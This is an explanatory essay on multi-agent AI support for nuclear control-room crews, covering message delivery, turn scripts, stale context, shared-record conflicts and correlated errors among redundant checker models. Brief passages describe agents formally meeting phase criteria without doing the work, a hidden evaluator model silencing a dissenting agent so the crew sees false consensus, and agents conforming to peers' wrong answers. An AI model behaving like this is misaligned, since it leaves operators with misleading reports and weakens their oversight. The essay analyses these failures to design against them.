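Hildebrandt starts by limiting who is in the conversation. A plant can replace a single shared room with specialist rooms for procedures, alarms or maintenance, which send short updates to a main room where the crew reads them. This keeps detail away from people and agents who do not need it. But it also adds a step between a finding and the crew, where the finding can get lost, and groups in separate rooms may form conflicting pictures of the plant.

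Broadcast delivery sends a message to every agent in a room. It suits an open search for explanations, when several different answers are welcome, but the agents may all reply at once. Directed delivery sends the message to one agent, much as a supervisor puts a question to one person by name. Nonomura and Mori's results support this approach. But the sender has to know whom to ask, and a busy operator may end up relaying messages between agents. If the question never reaches the one agent that has read a pump's maintenance record, the discussion will lack that information.

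A software queue holds the agents' finished replies in order of priority, and the operator releases them one at a time. *Delivery Modes*, a page of Hildebrandt's wiki, calls this a flow gate. The agents can still work in parallel, so five agents that need 8 seconds each finish in about 8 seconds instead of 40. However, parallel work mixes the agents' entries in the log, and investigators have to untangle them after an incident.

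In a queue, an urgent reply may wait behind a routine one, and every reply gets older as it waits. *Delivery Modes* therefore reserves immediate delivery for urgent safety information. The murder mystery suggests that the agents shouldn't decide what is urgent, because their scores can't be used to sort the queue if every message gets 7 or more out of 9. The alarm priorities that the plant's engineers have already set would be a better basis.

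### Pass messages and turn budgets

An agent with nothing to add can log a pass message with its reason, for instance that another agent has already answered, that the question is outside its role, or that it lacks evidence. Anyone reading the log can then tell a deliberate silence from a timeout or a message that never arrived. In Hildebrandt's design, a pass does not trigger further replies or fill up the other agents' contexts. A pass still requires a model call, because the software cannot otherwise find out that the agent has nothing to add.

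The harder problem is an agent that passes when it should speak. Jarvis's results give some idea of how often this could happen: it missed 9% of the gaps in the group's information and 23% of the wrong statements, although many of those statements drew on another document that it could not check. In a team, each agent may also have a plausible reason to pass. The alarm monitor passes because the question concerns a procedure, the procedure agent passes because it concerns a pump, and the pump specialist passes because it assumes that the alarm monitor has answered. The question then goes unanswered, even though the operator expected one of the agents to cover it.

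Software can easily detect when every agent passes on a question by counting the passes. It could then tell the operator that no agent has answered, or send the question to one agent that is not allowed to pass. A single wrong pass among several good answers is much harder to detect. Engineers could measure how often agents wrongly pass by planting questions, before the system is used, that a particular agent ought to answer.

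A turn budget limits how many messages the agents can exchange before a human joins in or the discussion stops. It is easy to implement and eventually ends every loop. A generous budget still allows a lot of useless text, as the 25-turn conversations showed. If the budget is too tight, it can cut off an argument just before somebody finds the mistake, and the discussion then looks finished. A budget is safer if the last message has to list what remains unresolved.

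### Scripts and the hidden evaluator

Conversation is only one way of sharing out turns. Sacks and colleagues placed it at one end of a range, with each turn settled as it comes. A formal debate, which fixes the order in advance, is near the other end, and a meeting with a chairperson lies between them. Hildebrandt moves agents towards the debate end for serious analysis. His script sets the starting conditions, the roles, the order of turns, the goal of each phase and the points at which a human can step in. A review of a plant transient might go through six phases:

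1. recognise the event
2. verify the signals
3. find the relevant procedures
4. compare competing explanations
5. consider the burden on the operators
6. prepare a final briefing

Each phase needs a completion criterion based on the work rather than on whether all agents agree, since agents may stop arguing just because they have run out of things to say. For signal verification, the criterion might be that the agents have compared the suspect reading with those of two other instruments in the past minute.

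Scripts take time, and they can fail when an event doesn't fit the phases. If a new alarm sounds during the fourth phase, the script must allow a return to the first. Agents can also formally meet a criterion without doing the work properly. Sacks and colleagues observed that turns get longer as more of their order is fixed in advance. A speaker who cannot lose the turn has less reason to be brief, so a script must also limit the length of each turn.

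The script also needs something to apply it, and Hildebrandt proposes a private evaluator, which may be a small model, a fixed rule or a reviewer agent. After each substantial turn, the evaluator judges whether the discussion has moved forward, whether the phase is complete and who should speak next. The crew does not see these judgements in the conversation but should be able to inspect them. *ARGSBASE* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2026) presents a similar working system, in which a moderator agent assigns roles and manages turns among several models and a human user.

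*Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5* (Meiklejohn, 2026) reports that in a 2025 travel-planning study by Ou and colleagues, an agent directing the conversation cut errors by 13.5% in the areas it targeted. A shared notebook helped more, cutting invented details by 18%, so writing facts down where every agent can read them may matter more than choosing speakers well.

If the evaluator is a model, it adds a delay after every turn. Its errors can also be hard to see. If it classifies a dissenting agent as a distraction and stops calling on that agent, the crew reads an orderly discussion with no objections. A fixed rule that gives the adversarial reviewer a turn before any phase closes, regardless of the evaluator's judgment, would reduce that risk.

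### Five agents in an alarm cascade

*Scenario 3*, one of Hildebrandt's thought experiments, tests these controls with a reactor transient that sets off alarms faster than the operators can process them. Two agents analyse the reactor's cooling system and the steam side of the plant. A third separates the important alarms from those that are only consequences. A fourth follows the emergency procedures, and a synthesiser combines the results.

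If nothing controls delivery, each agent writes 200 to 400 tokens at the same time. At about three quarters of a word per token, the crew would have 750 to 1,500 words to read in addition to the alarms, which would take three to six minutes at 250 words a minute.

With a queue, the operator first receives the procedure agent's message about what to do, then the alarm agent's account of the cause, and then the synthesiser's overall picture. The two analysts' reports appear only on request. The table assumes that each agent takes 8 seconds and that the synthesiser waits for the other four. It also assumes, optimistically, that the operator does nothing but read.

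| Time | Everything shown immediately | Replies held in a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | Four messages, 600 to 1,200 words | One message on the procedure, 150 to 300 words |
| 16 seconds | The synthesiser adds a fifth message | The synthesiser's message is ready and waiting |
| About 45 to 80 seconds | The operator has read one message, perhaps not the most useful one | The operator knows which procedure applies and can release the next message |
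| About 2 to 4 minutes | Two messages are still unread | The operator has read all three messages |

The queue mainly helps by putting the most useful message first. It also hides the synthesiser's delay, because the synthesiser finishes while the operator is still reading. But three messages still take roughly two to three and a half minutes to read, which is too long. Shorter messages would help more. If each agent had to keep to about 60 words, the operator could read all five messages in just over a minute, and the first in about 15 seconds.

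The fixed order has its own risks. If the procedure agent has chosen the wrong procedure, the crew may start on it before reading the diagnosis that would have shown the mistake. And if the water level in a steam generator starts to fall quickly, the analyst that notices is one of the two that speak only on request, and the operator has no reason to ask. A raised hand like the one in Jarvis would help. It could be one line with the agent's name, the reading and the time, shown only when the reading crosses a limit the plant has set in advance.

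## Stale information and conflicting pictures of the situation

Each agent works from a snapshot of the plant in its context, but the plant changes continuously, so a warning can reach the operator at the right moment and still describe the plant as it was a minute ago. Hildebrandt considers this mismatch the most fundamental problem his design leaves unsolved. The evidence on it consists of calculations, design scenarios, and experiments with video games, mathematics problems and software agents, and none of it comes from a working control room.

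### How often the plant changes during an answer

Suppose that relevant events arrive at random at an average rate r, and that an agent takes a time L to get from snapshot to answer. Divide L into n short intervals. The chance of an event in any one interval is about rL/n, so the chance that all n intervals pass without one is (1 − rL/n)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches exp(−rL). The chance that at least one event arrives during the answer is therefore

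P = 1 − exp(−rL)

If ten alarms arrive in ten minutes, r is one per minute. In *Scenario 5*, one of Hildebrandt's thought experiments, seven agents support a crew dealing with a loss of reactor coolant, and each agent takes 8 seconds. Running in parallel, they take about 8 seconds in total, so rL is 0.13 and P is about 12%. Running in sequence, they take 7 × 8 = 56 seconds, which raises rL to 0.93 and P to about 61%.

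The 8-second figure is optimistic, because the synthesiser waits for the specialists' reports, and the SA Bridge, which rewrites the result for the operators, waits for the synthesiser. At 8 seconds each, the three stages take 24 seconds. If alarms arrive at one a minute, the answer then has a 33% chance of missing at least one. Harder questions take much longer. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2025) reports that one open model needed more than six minutes on average for a programming problem. At the same alarm rate, an answer that takes six minutes has a 99.8% chance of missing at least one alarm.

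Running the agents in sequence also has an advantage. Each agent gets a new snapshot that can include the earlier replies, so only the first agent's information is 56 seconds old at the end. When the agents run in parallel, all seven miss the same 8 seconds. If an alarm sounds in that time, none of the seven answers will reflect it, so their agreement is not evidence that nothing has changed.

The formula assumes that events are independent, that their rate is constant and that every alarm matters. Real alarms come in bursts, because one fault sets off many. Software also tends to call agents when an alarm sounds, when more alarms are likely to follow, so the formula probably understates the risk during a transient. But many alarms are irrelevant to a particular answer. If only one in five is relevant, the chances fall to 3% and 17%. L should also include the time the answer spends in a queue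 and the time the operator takes to read it.

### Timestamps and freshness checks

The simplest remedy is to timestamp every reading. This helps a person who looks at the timestamp, but an agent may not use it. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models on conversations in which the agent had looked something up and the user asked about it again after a gap. The agent could answer from the old result or look again, and the researchers scored its choice against human judgments of which was better. Guessing would score 50%. Without timestamps, the best model scored just above 55%, and with them no model scored more than 65%.

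Timestamps appeared in fewer than 4% of one model family's written reasoning traces. A one-line reminder that time had passed made little difference. Detailed rules with examples helped some reasoning models, and training on the task helped the small open models a great deal. Newer models may do better, but a plant need not rely on a model to track elapsed time, because ordinary software can compare two clock readings.

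A freshness check makes software reject any reading older than a set limit. Turning the formula round gives the limit that keeps the chance of an unseen change below p:

L = −ln(1 − p) / r

For p = 5% and one event a minute, the limit is about 3 seconds, less than the 8 seconds an agent needs to answer. For a pump whose status changes once a week on average, the limit is 8.6 hours. But that pump may trip in the first minute of a transient, when a limit based on normal operation would be far too long.

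It is better to check again when the answer is ready. The software has the alarm log, so it doesn't have to estimate whether something has happened. It can compare the readings behind the answer with their present values, then deliver the answer, mark it as out of date or run the agent again. Knowing what the answer depended on is the hard part, because a tool call leaves a record but a fact the agent got from another agent's message may not. Hildebrandt lists detecting stale-context errors among the problems his prototype does not solve.

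### Cancelling or interrupting an agent

When a relevant event arrives midway, the software can cancel the answer and start again. If every event forces a restart, an attempt succeeds with probability exp(−rL), so on average exp(rL) − 1 attempts fail first. Each failure uses up one event, and events arrive at rate r, so the average time to a finished answer is

(exp(rL) − 1) / r

If events arrive at random, averaging one a minute, and each one cancels and restarts the answer in progress, an answer that needs 8 seconds without interruption takes about 9 seconds on average. One that needs 56 seconds takes about 93 seconds, and one that needs six minutes takes nearly seven hours. Cancelling on every event therefore suits short answers, but long ones have to be restarted only for events that justify it.

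According to *Asynchronous Reasoning* (2025), an agent that receives new input while thinking usually either discards its incomplete thoughts or finishes them first. A third option is to give the agent the new information mid-thought and let it carry on. Wu and colleagues tried this by interrupting open models partway through mathematics and programming problems with a correction, such as a changed number.

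Corrections to the problem lowered the model's accuracy by as much as 60%, and late corrections lowered it most. In roughly 80% of the errors after an early correction, the model doubted the correction and continued with the original problem. The researchers added a short passage in the model's voice, stating that it had verified the correction. This eliminated the difficulty on the easier mathematics sets and reduced it on the harder ones, usually with less computation than starting again. In a control room, the same passage could be dangerous, because an agent that treats every correction as verified will also accept a misheard remark. Software should add the passage only to readings that the software has checked.

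When asked to hurry on hard problems, some models abandoned their reasoning almost at once, and accuracy dropped by up to 30%.

Video games that keep running while the model thinks more closely resemble a plant whose state keeps changing. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) built three such games for *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*. An agent that reasoned at length scored 0.92 out of 1 when it had plenty of time and 0.05 under the heaviest time pressure. In the game Snake, it hit a wall because it followed a plan made for a position the snake had already left. The researchers then paired the slow model with a fast one that saw the latest state of the game and could read the slow model's unfinished reasoning. The pair scored 0.90 with plenty of time and 0.58 under the heaviest pressure.

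Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, instead trained a small model to receive new game states while it was reasoning. On Snake, this raised its score from 0.56 to 0.94 at the mildest of three time pressures but hardly helped at the other two. Scores at those two rose to 0.90 and 0.85 only when the researchers also increased the pressure gradually during training. Together with the results on corrections, this suggests that a model given new information must also have learned to use it.

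Some newer systems take in information continuously, so the snapshot is not a permanent limit of the technology. In *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026) got existing models to accept new input while reasoning, including for monitoring computer systems, without training them for the task. *Interaction Models*, a research preview from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a model that alternates between input and output every 200 milliseconds. But this model passes slow reasoning to a second model in the background, whose analysis can still go out of date. The company also says that very long sessions need careful management of the context, which would apply to a control room shift.

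### How agents come to hold different pictures

With several agents, each can be out of date in its own way. An agent perceives only what is in its context window, as *Situation Awareness*, a page of Hildebrandt's wiki, points out. Two agents in the same room can therefore know different things for several reasons:

- One has run since the start of the shift, and the other joined or restarted an hour ago.
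- Their software summarised the older messages at different times and kept different details.
- They follow different threads, which are side conversations within the room.
- They searched the plant's documents for the same thing and retrieved different pages.
- One has called a tool and has a newer reading than everyone else.

The wiki page *Context Divergence* estimates how soon agents need summaries of their shared history. Eight agents that each write about 300 tokens every 45 seconds produce 3,200 tokens a minute. If every agent receives every message, a window of 128,000 tokens fills in 40 minutes. A window of a million tokens lasts a little over five hours, or less once alarms and tool results take up space too. Once the window is full, each agent works from a shortened version of the history, and these versions may differ.

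The page classifies this as a failure of perception, the first level of situation awareness, which better reasoning would not fix. So when two agents disagree, it makes sense to compare what each has read before asking them to debate, because they may be reasoning equally well from different facts.

Some divergence is deliberate. In *Scenario 7*, the instrument analyst and the specifications tracker share a thread while the process analyst works in a separate one. The separation guards against attentional tunnelling, but a synthesiser or the operator then has to assemble the overall picture.

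### A pump that is available in only one thread

Hildebrandt mentions a case where a procedure thread assumes a pump is available while an alarm thread has established that it isn't. The case might develop as follows, with illustrative times and messages.

| Time | Procedure thread | Alarm thread |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Procedure agent reads the status of feedwater pump B: available | Alarm agent: no change |
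| 10:04 | No message | Alarm agent: pump B has tripped and is unavailable |
| 10:05 | An operator asks what to do if the flow from pump A falls. The agent quotes the step that starts pump B and adds that the pump is available | Agents discuss the cause of the trip |
| 10:07 | Summary: pump B is the backup | Summary: pump B tripped, cause not yet known |

At 10:08 the coordinator combines the two summaries: "The cause of pump B's trip is not yet known. If flow from pump A falls, start pump B." An operator would probably notice the contradiction because the briefing includes both statements. In a shorter briefing, the coordinator might cut the first sentence as a detail and leave the crew relying on a pump that is unavailable.

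Each message makes sense within its own thread. The procedure agent went wrong at 10:05, when it treated a three-minute-old reading as current. If the 60-second limit in its role instruction had also covered pump status, the agent would have checked again and found the trip. The limit would not have helped if the pump had tripped at 10:06, after the agent had answered. The 10:07 summary made matters worse by omitting the time of the reading, so nobody could see how old the claim was.

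Suppose the alarm agent had timed out at 10:03. The last message in its thread would be "no change", which looks like confirmation that pump B is fine. *Degradation and Recovery* proposes heartbeat monitoring, where software regularly checks that each agent is still running. That would detect a crash, but an agent can pass the check while working from old information. Hildebrandt also wants the room to display how slowly each agent is responding and when it last received context and a tool result. A line such as "alarm agent: alarms last read at 10:02" would reveal the gap whatever the cause, if somebody looked at it.

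### Shared records and conflicting writes

Both threads could use one structured record of equipment status, with a value, source and time for each entry. The procedure agent would then find the trip without following the alarm thread. But several agents may write to the record, which creates other problems.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many apparent communication failures between agents are problems that database engineers have long known. One is the lost update. Suppose the alarm agent and the procedure agent both open the record at 10:04. The alarm agent changes pump B's entry to "unavailable". The procedure agent then adds a question about another pump and saves its whole copy, which still lists pump B as available. This overwrites the alarm agent's change without an error message. A database operation usually takes milliseconds, but an agent can spend minutes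 between reading a record and writing to it.

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related failure on a group of servers. One agent was repairing services that ran a faulty software version, while another was making a test copy of one of those services. The second agent read the faulty version before the first had repaired it, and the first had listed the services before the copy existed. Both reported success, but the faulty copy remained. The agents never changed the same object, so giving every record a single owner would not have prevented the failure.

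The researchers then compared remedies on ten pairs of tasks designed to conflict. Without coordination, only 13% of trials ended correctly. Locking, which keeps other agents away from a record while one is using it, often left two agents waiting for each other and was only 4% faster than running the agents one after the other. Discarding an agent's work after a conflict was slower than running the agents one after the other and used 1.83 times as many tokens.

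The best method was to notify the affected agent and let it repair only the work that depended on the change. This was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents in turn, but correctness was about 5% lower. In five of 100 trials, the agent received the notice and wrongly judged it irrelevant. A procedure agent could likewise dismiss a notice that pump B has tripped, so the software should force agents to reread safety-critical entries when they change.

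Software can also merge simultaneous edits automatically. Merging saves every character but cannot check whether the result makes sense, so the lines "pump B available" and "pump B unavailable" could both survive. In *CodeCRDT* (2025), merging never failed, but a preliminary check of 60 runs found contradictions in the code in roughly 5–10% of cases. In *AgentRoom*, two agents working in automatically merged files scored 0.575 for quality, not much better than a single agent's 0.544. When they could also claim files and post messages, they scored 0.669. The samples were small, but the results suggest that agents still need to coordinate when software merges their edits.

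A version check is stricter. The system in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) rejects a write if the file, or another file it depends on, has changed since the agent read it. It then sends the agent the current contents so the agent can try again. *S-Bus* (2026) explains that checking dependencies matters because an agent may read one record and write to another. If a plan relies on pump B and pump B's record has changed, the plan would still pass a check on the plan alone. But the software can check only the reads it can detect, and according to Lyu and colleagues, it could not detect 74% of reads in one S-Bus test.

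Hildebrandt asks that each change to a shared record carry the writer's identity, a version history and a comparison that people can see. He also asks that software detect conflicts, which his prototype does not yet do. Even a record without conflicts can be wrong about the plant, because a pump can trip while the file is locked.

### Reconciliation turns and summaries

In a reconciliation turn, a coordinator compares the assumptions in each thread. If this happens every five minutes, a new contradiction lasts two and a half minutes on average before anyone looks for it. Checking whenever the shared record changes would be faster. For example, when pump B trips, software could notify every thread that has mentioned the pump. An agent that is already writing would still miss the notice, which Yang and colleagues call a stale correction. The software should therefore also hold that agent's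 answer until the agent has checked it against the notice.

Agents should settle a factual conflict with evidence rather than discussion. Hildebrandt warns that they tend to adopt one another's framing before the evidence supports it, so agreement between the two threads might mean only that one deferred to the other. A new reading of the pump's status takes a moment and is much better evidence than their agreement. Other disagreements can't be tested so quickly, such as whether a sensor is drifting or the coolant is really getting warmer. In those cases, the coordinator should report both views and say what evidence would decide between them.

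The same applies to summaries, which are unavoidable on a long shift. Hildebrandt says they should keep decisions, open questions, disagreements, sources and times, mark stale information, and separate observations from interpretations. A better summary at 10:07 would have read: "Pump B tripped at 10:04, according to the alarm log. The procedure thread is still relying on a 10:02 reading that showed the pump as available. Nobody has confirmed whether the pump can restart."

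A summary such as "pump B is the backup" leaves out details, and the agent that writes it has to guess which ones will matter. A slight vibration in pump A at 9:40 may seem trivial until pump B trips and the crew depends on pump A. Fixed fields help because software can check that the agent has filled them in, but not that it has included the right facts. The full log should stay available so that agents and operators can trace a claim to its source and correct the summary, though they will do so only if something makes them suspect that a detail is missing.

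## Redundant agents and errors they share

Designers can have a second agent check the first one's answer, just as a reactor crew has a second operator check changes to core power, to catch an old reading or a misquoted procedure before the crew acts. This check helps less the more often both agents make the same mistake. The evidence comes from test questions, forecasts, computer programs and simulations, and none of it involves a working crew.

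### Two checks with a common cause

If two checks each miss a wrong answer with probability q, and their misses are independent, both miss it with probability q². With q = 0.05, that probability is 0.0025, so both checks would miss about one in every 400 wrong answers.

Real safeguards often fail together. One burst pipe can flood two pumps, and one outdated drawing can mislead two engineers. Reliability engineers call this common-cause failure. They often model it with the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that come from events which disable the whole group. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), a paper on reliability mathematics, the beta factor comes from Fleming and is still the default model in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems. If a share b of each check's misses has a common cause, then

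P(both miss) = bq + ((1 − b)q)²

The term bq covers errors that both checks miss for the same reason, and the other term covers separate misses that happen to coincide. With q = 0.05 and b = 0.3, the total is 0.015 + 0.0012 ≈ 0.016, so both checks miss about one wrong answer in 62. That is about six and a half times the rate for independent checks, but about a third of the rate for a single check. The table shows what would lower it further.

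| Arrangement | Wrong answers that every check misses |
|---|---|
| Two checks, q = 0.05, b = 0.3 | 1.6% |
| A third check with the same common cause | 1.5% |
| Two checks that each miss half as many errors (q = 0.025) | 0.8% |
| Two checks with fewer shared causes (b = 0.1) | 0.7% |

A third check hardly helps because it cannot remove the shared part. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, finds a similar limit in a theory where some errors are harder to catch than others. The errors that survive the early checks are the harder ones, so each later check catches a smaller share of them. In one of Han's examples, half the answers are wrong to begin with and each check passes 30% of the wrong ones. After five checks, the independence formula predicts that 0.24% of the accepted answers are wrong. With a correlation of 0.3 between checks, the figure is 4.7%.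 Han tested the theory only on synthetic data, but the theory and the table both favor changing the model family or the source of evidence before adding more checks.

The 0.3 in the table is only an example. When errors are rare, b is close to the correlation between two checks' errors. Researchers have measured this correlation for many pairs of models.

### Different models, same wrong answers

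Agents that run on the same or similar models can fail on the same inputs. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, call this "monoculture collapse" in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). In their hypothetical example, five fraud-detection agents that are variants of one base model all miss a new kind of fraud, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. Reid and colleagues think the risk is highest with a single base model, but point out that different models also share much of their training data, design and training methods.

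In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models make the same mistakes, using two public collections of multiple-choice results: Helm (71 models, 14,042 questions) and HuggingFace (349 models, 12,032 questions). When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on Helm, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% of the time on HuggingFace, where it would give 13%.

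Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so part of this agreement may come from the questions. Even so, two agents that make the same mistake will still seem to a crew to confirm each other. The percentages are not values of b, because they don't account for how often both models are wrong.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation itself. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs of sentences. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

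n / (1 + (n − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The correct label was the majority vote of 100 people, who sometimes disagreed widely, so some of the "errors" were probably defensible readings. Kohli found about the same number of effective votes when models chose the better of two responses, a different kind of task.

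The highest correlations come from forecasting, but they are easy to misread. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions whose outcomes were known. The errors of each pair of models had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82. Spiro concludes that the three behave like a single oracle with some noise. But the error here is the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so both errors in a pair contain the same outcome. Imagine two forecasters who each pick a random number between 0 and 1. If half the questions turn out "yes", the variance of the outcome is 1/4 and that of each forecast is 1/12, so the correlation between their errors is

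(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

even though the forecasts have nothing to do with each other. The study's figures therefore cannot serve as estimates of b. Its better evidence of a shared fault is that all three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

The clearest contrary result comes from *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which found that the failures of four models hardly overlapped in a simulated nuclear control room. The amount of overlap evidently depends on the task, so a plant would have to measure it on cases like its own.

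### Does a different provider help?

Hildebrandt wants safety checks to run on a different base model from the agent they check. Studies differ on how much changing providers helps.

Kim, Garg and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies did, by about 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 points on Helm. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even across companies, and on Helm, accuracy mattered more than whether the models came from the same company. Also on Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

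In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), Ross, So and colleagues had seven models make trading decisions in 64 scenarios. They removed the part of each decision that followed from the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared what was left. Pairs of more capable models behaved more alike, while sharing a provider made no significant difference. Seven models give only 21 pairs, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect of provider. It also measured how similarly the models behaved, and similar behaviour is not always an error.

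Model family seems to matter in *SynthAVE* (2026), where 21 model configurations judged product data and their errors correlated at 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. If two checks each missed 5% of errors, about 2.8% of errors would get past both at the within-family correlation and 1.9% at the cross-family correlation, compared with 0.25% if the checks were independent. This assumes that the correlations also hold for rarer errors. By contrast, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that different small models' errors correlated at 0.59 when they estimated quantities, and that models of the same family were not detectably more alike. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), limiting panels to one judge per family brought small gains on two tasks and almost none on another.

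Using a different provider is therefore a sensible precaution, but it removes only part of the problem. Better models also make fewer errors, which makes the finding about capability less alarming. If an upgrade cut q from 0.05 to 0.02 but doubled b from 0.3 to 0.6, 1.2% of wrong answers would get past both checks, down from 1.6%.

Designers can also look for dissimilar models directly. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and used a text-compression program to measure how differently each pair organised its text. Pairs that differed more shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. The relationship was modest, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after accounting for capability and similarity of meaning. The measure might help a plant shortlist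 pairs to test on its own cases. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on models that build and test software, recommends repeating such measurements whenever a model is updated.

### How much a vote gains

Redundant programs written by people also share errors. In N-version programming, which software engineers tried long before LLMs, separate teams write the same program and a vote among the versions decides the output. In a well-known experiment, Knight and Leveson found that the teams' programs often failed on the same inputs, partly because people read ambiguous specifications in the same way.

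Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested the same idea on programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. That was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently, and the share fell below 30% when one model had written all the programs. *Epistemic Independence* states that checking by the same model adds no safety margin. The programming results suggest that it adds some, but much less than a designer who assumed independence would expect.

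A majority vote can be less accurate than the best model in the group. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the votes don't show which one.

In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested voting on a safety-related task. Three agents using different models read saved pages from the European Chemicals Agency and listed the official hazard statements for nine substances, ten times each. The best agent made no mistakes in 90 runs, the middle one failed in 7 of 87, and the worst, a small local model, failed in 30 of 90. The vote failed once in 90 runs. This was about as good as the best agent and far better than the worst, so the main benefit of voting was protection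 against choosing the wrong model.

The vote failed once, when a server error removed one agent's answer. The two remaining agents then had to agree on every hazard statement, and one had left a statement out. Tunctürk and colleagues also calculated that if the voting software itself failed on 5% of requests, voting would lose most of its advantage over the middle agent. The failure shows that engineers need to test the rule that combines the answers, including how it handles a missing answer. The experiment covered only nine substances, too few to show whether the vote or the best agent is more reliable.

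### What the 88% and 50% measured

Hildebrandt treats the 88% for separate model instances, compared with 50% for one model playing every role, as evidence that separate agents make separate errors. The experiment that produced these figures did not measure whether the agents' errors were separate.

In *Simulating Strategic Reasoning*, Sreedhar and Chilton (2024) simulated the ultimatum game, in which one player offers the other a share of a dollar and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Each simulated player was either greedy or fair, and each game lasted five rounds. In one design, a single model wrote both players' strategies and then played out all the rounds. In the other, each player was a separate agent that could not see the other's personality. Play matched human behavior in 35 of 40 games (88%) with separate agents, compared with 20 of 40 (50%) with the single model.

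Both designs used GPT-4, and neither agent checked the other's work. There was no error for one agent to catch, so the result provides no evidence about b. It suggests that a model plays two parties more convincingly when each party has private information, but the comparison is imperfect because the separate agents also ran on different software with its own memory and planning steps.

### When agents see each other's answers

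Agents that make separate errors can come to share them once they communicate. Reid and colleagues distinguish monoculture, which comes from how designers build the system, from conformity bias, in which agents adopt and reinforce each other's errors. Conformity bias can affect agents even when they run on completely different models.

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, had four small open models answer 2,500 questions. Each model then saw the answers of six invented colleagues and answered again. When three colleagues were right and three gave different wrong answers, the models gave up a correct answer 15.6% of the time. When all six gave the same wrong answer, this rose to 62.9%. Six correct colleagues had a smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%.

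The comparison is slightly biased against correction, because the questions that a model first gets wrong are probably harder. The colleagues also gave no reasons, which agents in a control room presumably would. When the colleagues unanimously supported a wrong answer, Gemma-2-9B abandoned 18% of its correct answers and Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 96%. Larger current models may resist better, so a plant would have to test the ones it plans to use. For a human baseline, *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) uses psychologist Solomon Asch's 1951 finding that people followed a unanimous wrong group in about 32% of trials.

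Simple instructions did not solve the problem. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the harm only when all the colleagues were wrong. Asking them to reflect made them less likely to change any answer, including a wrong one.

Discussion can also leave agents more confident than any of them was at the start. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example in which seven agents begin split four to three, each with a confidence between 0.55 and 0.63. Three rounds later they have settled on the wrong answer, and an agent that first opposed it now supports it with a confidence of 0.80. An operator who sees only the final round would take this for strong agreement.

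The safest order is for each agent to record its answer and evidence before seeing anyone else's. The room can then show the answers together, and the agents can discuss them without overwriting the originals. The adversarial reviewer should also start from the plant data, because a reviewer that first reads five matching conclusions is in the same position as the models in Qu and colleagues' experiment.

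### Two models and a rule checker

*Scenario 4*, another of Hildebrandt's thought experiments, combines several of these precautions. An agent running on Model A reads the plant data and the procedures and recommends an action that affects safety. An agent running on Model B, from another provider, receives the same plant data but not the recommendation, and reaches its own conclusion. A rule checker then compares both outputs with a knowledge graph, a structured database of the plant's operating limits, the conditions under which equipment counts as usable, and the requirements for starting each procedure.

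Suppose Model A concludes that the drifting temperature sensor has failed and recommends taking its channel out of service. Model B examines the readings without receiving Model A's output. The rule checker looks up whether the plant's licence allows operation with that channel out and what the crew must do first. How independently the three fail depends on the cause of the error, though Hildebrandt describes them as independent layers. The entries below are inferences from how each part works, not test results.

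| Cause of error | Model A | Model B | Rule checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slip in Model A's reasoning | Wrong | Probably right | Catches it if the answer breaks a written rule |
| A misconception common in training text | Wrong | Quite possibly wrong too | Catches it if the answer breaks a written rule |
| A second faulty sensor that supports the wrong diagnosis | Wrong | Wrong | Misses it unless a rule compares the instruments |
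| An alarm that sounds after both models take their snapshots | Out of date | Out of date | Catches it only by reading the plant again |
| A wrong or missing rule | Unaffected | Unaffected | Misses an error or blocks a good answer |
| An outage at Model A's provider | Stops | Continues | Continues |

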